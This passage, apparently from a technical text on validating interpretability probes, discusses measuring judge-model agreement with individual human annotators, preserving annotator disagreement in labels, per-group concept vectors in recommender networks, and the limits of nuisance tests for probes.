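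A judge model can serve as the second labeller, but it too needs to be compared with individual annotators. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) points out that agreement with a majority vote overstates agreement with a person. In that paper, the language model o3 judged whether pictures matched a description, and agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 to 0.61 between o3 and each of three human annotators, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 between the annotators themselves.

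When a model and a person disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with human coders mostly on texts where the humans also disagree with each other, and that different models disagree with each other more on the same texts. A researcher could therefore use disagreement between judge models as an easy way to find the positions that experts should check most carefully.

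### Keeping the disagreement

Combining the experts' ratings into one label discards their disagreement. Under a majority rule, five votes out of five for "safe" and three out of five both become "safe". In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) kept all five annotators' votes on whether the argument in each of 1,482 tweets left a premise or conclusion unstated. A model trained to predict how the votes would split captured the disagreement better than models trained in the usual ways, and it was just as good at predicting the majority. The model was fully fine-tuned, but a probe could learn from the same kind of labels.

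*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree: misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous instructions and real differences in values. A split vote doesn't show which reason applies, so the paper fits a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. Suppose chess experts are rating king safety. An expert who rated the wrong king has made a mistake that the researcher should correct. But if one expert worries about lasting weaknesses and another about immediate attacks, they have different ideas of safety, and correcting either expert's labels would destroy that information.

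In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained to predict film ratings. They searched the networks' representations of films for concept vectors matching the tags that users apply, such as "funny" or "violent". Users can disagree about a tag in two ways. They may agree on which of two films is more violent but differ on how violent a film must be to get the tag. Göpfert and colleagues handled this by training on comparisons between films tagged by the same user. Users may also mean different things by the same tag, as when "funny" means slapstick to one person and dry satire to another.

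For the second case, they divided the users into groups and trained a separate vector for each group. They then moved each user to the group whose vector best fitted that user's tags, and repeated both steps until the groups stopped changing. In artificial data where a tag had three meanings, a single vector ordered 61.5% of film pairs correctly, compared with 92.2% for separate vectors. For tags with one meaning, accuracy stayed at 99.2%.

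Real users' meanings are unknown, so Göpfert and colleagues created ambiguous tags by merging real ones. For example, they replaced "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" with "monsters", keeping one of the three meanings for each user. Separate vectors raised accuracy for this tag from 71.8% to 89.2%. Some of the gain comes from the grouping itself, since accuracy also rose from 50.5% to 59.3% for a meaningless tag that recorded whether a film came out in an odd year. But the merged tags gained about twice as much, 17 to 21 percentage points.

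The network had a usable direction for each meaning, so it did not represent "monsters" in a single way. If a panel's ratings of king safety split into two groups in the same way, a researcher could report two probes and say which group's idea each one follows. The odd-year tag shows that the researcher would also need a meaningless label for comparison, because groups can easily appear by chance in a small panel.

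### Nuisances that nobody has named

Nuisance edits, conflicting examples and the removal of a direction all require someone to name and label the rival explanation first. Researchers can detect a problem before they know its cause by changing the examples or the labeller, running a control task, looking for what the probe's largest errors have in common, or checking the probe against the program's play. To find the cause, they usually have to name a nuisance and return to the edits.

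Klein's proof also explains why passing all the tests isn't enough. Suppose we replace N with M, a property nobody has thought of. None of the edits change M, it is related to the concept in every set of examples, and it influences every labeller. A probe that outputs T + 0.5M will then pass the nuisance tests and stay stable across examples and labellers. It will also show no suspicious errors, because the labels contain the same mistake. Each new test reduces the number of properties that could be M, but no list of tests can rule them all out.

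Failing a test isn't conclusive either. In the toxicity experiment, the edits replaced one group's name with another's, and one of Klein's judges thought this changed the comment's toxicity in about half of the cases. If that judge was right, the probe's score should have changed in those cases. For a concept like the initiative, which grandmasters define differently, the same change in score could be correct under one definition and an error under another.
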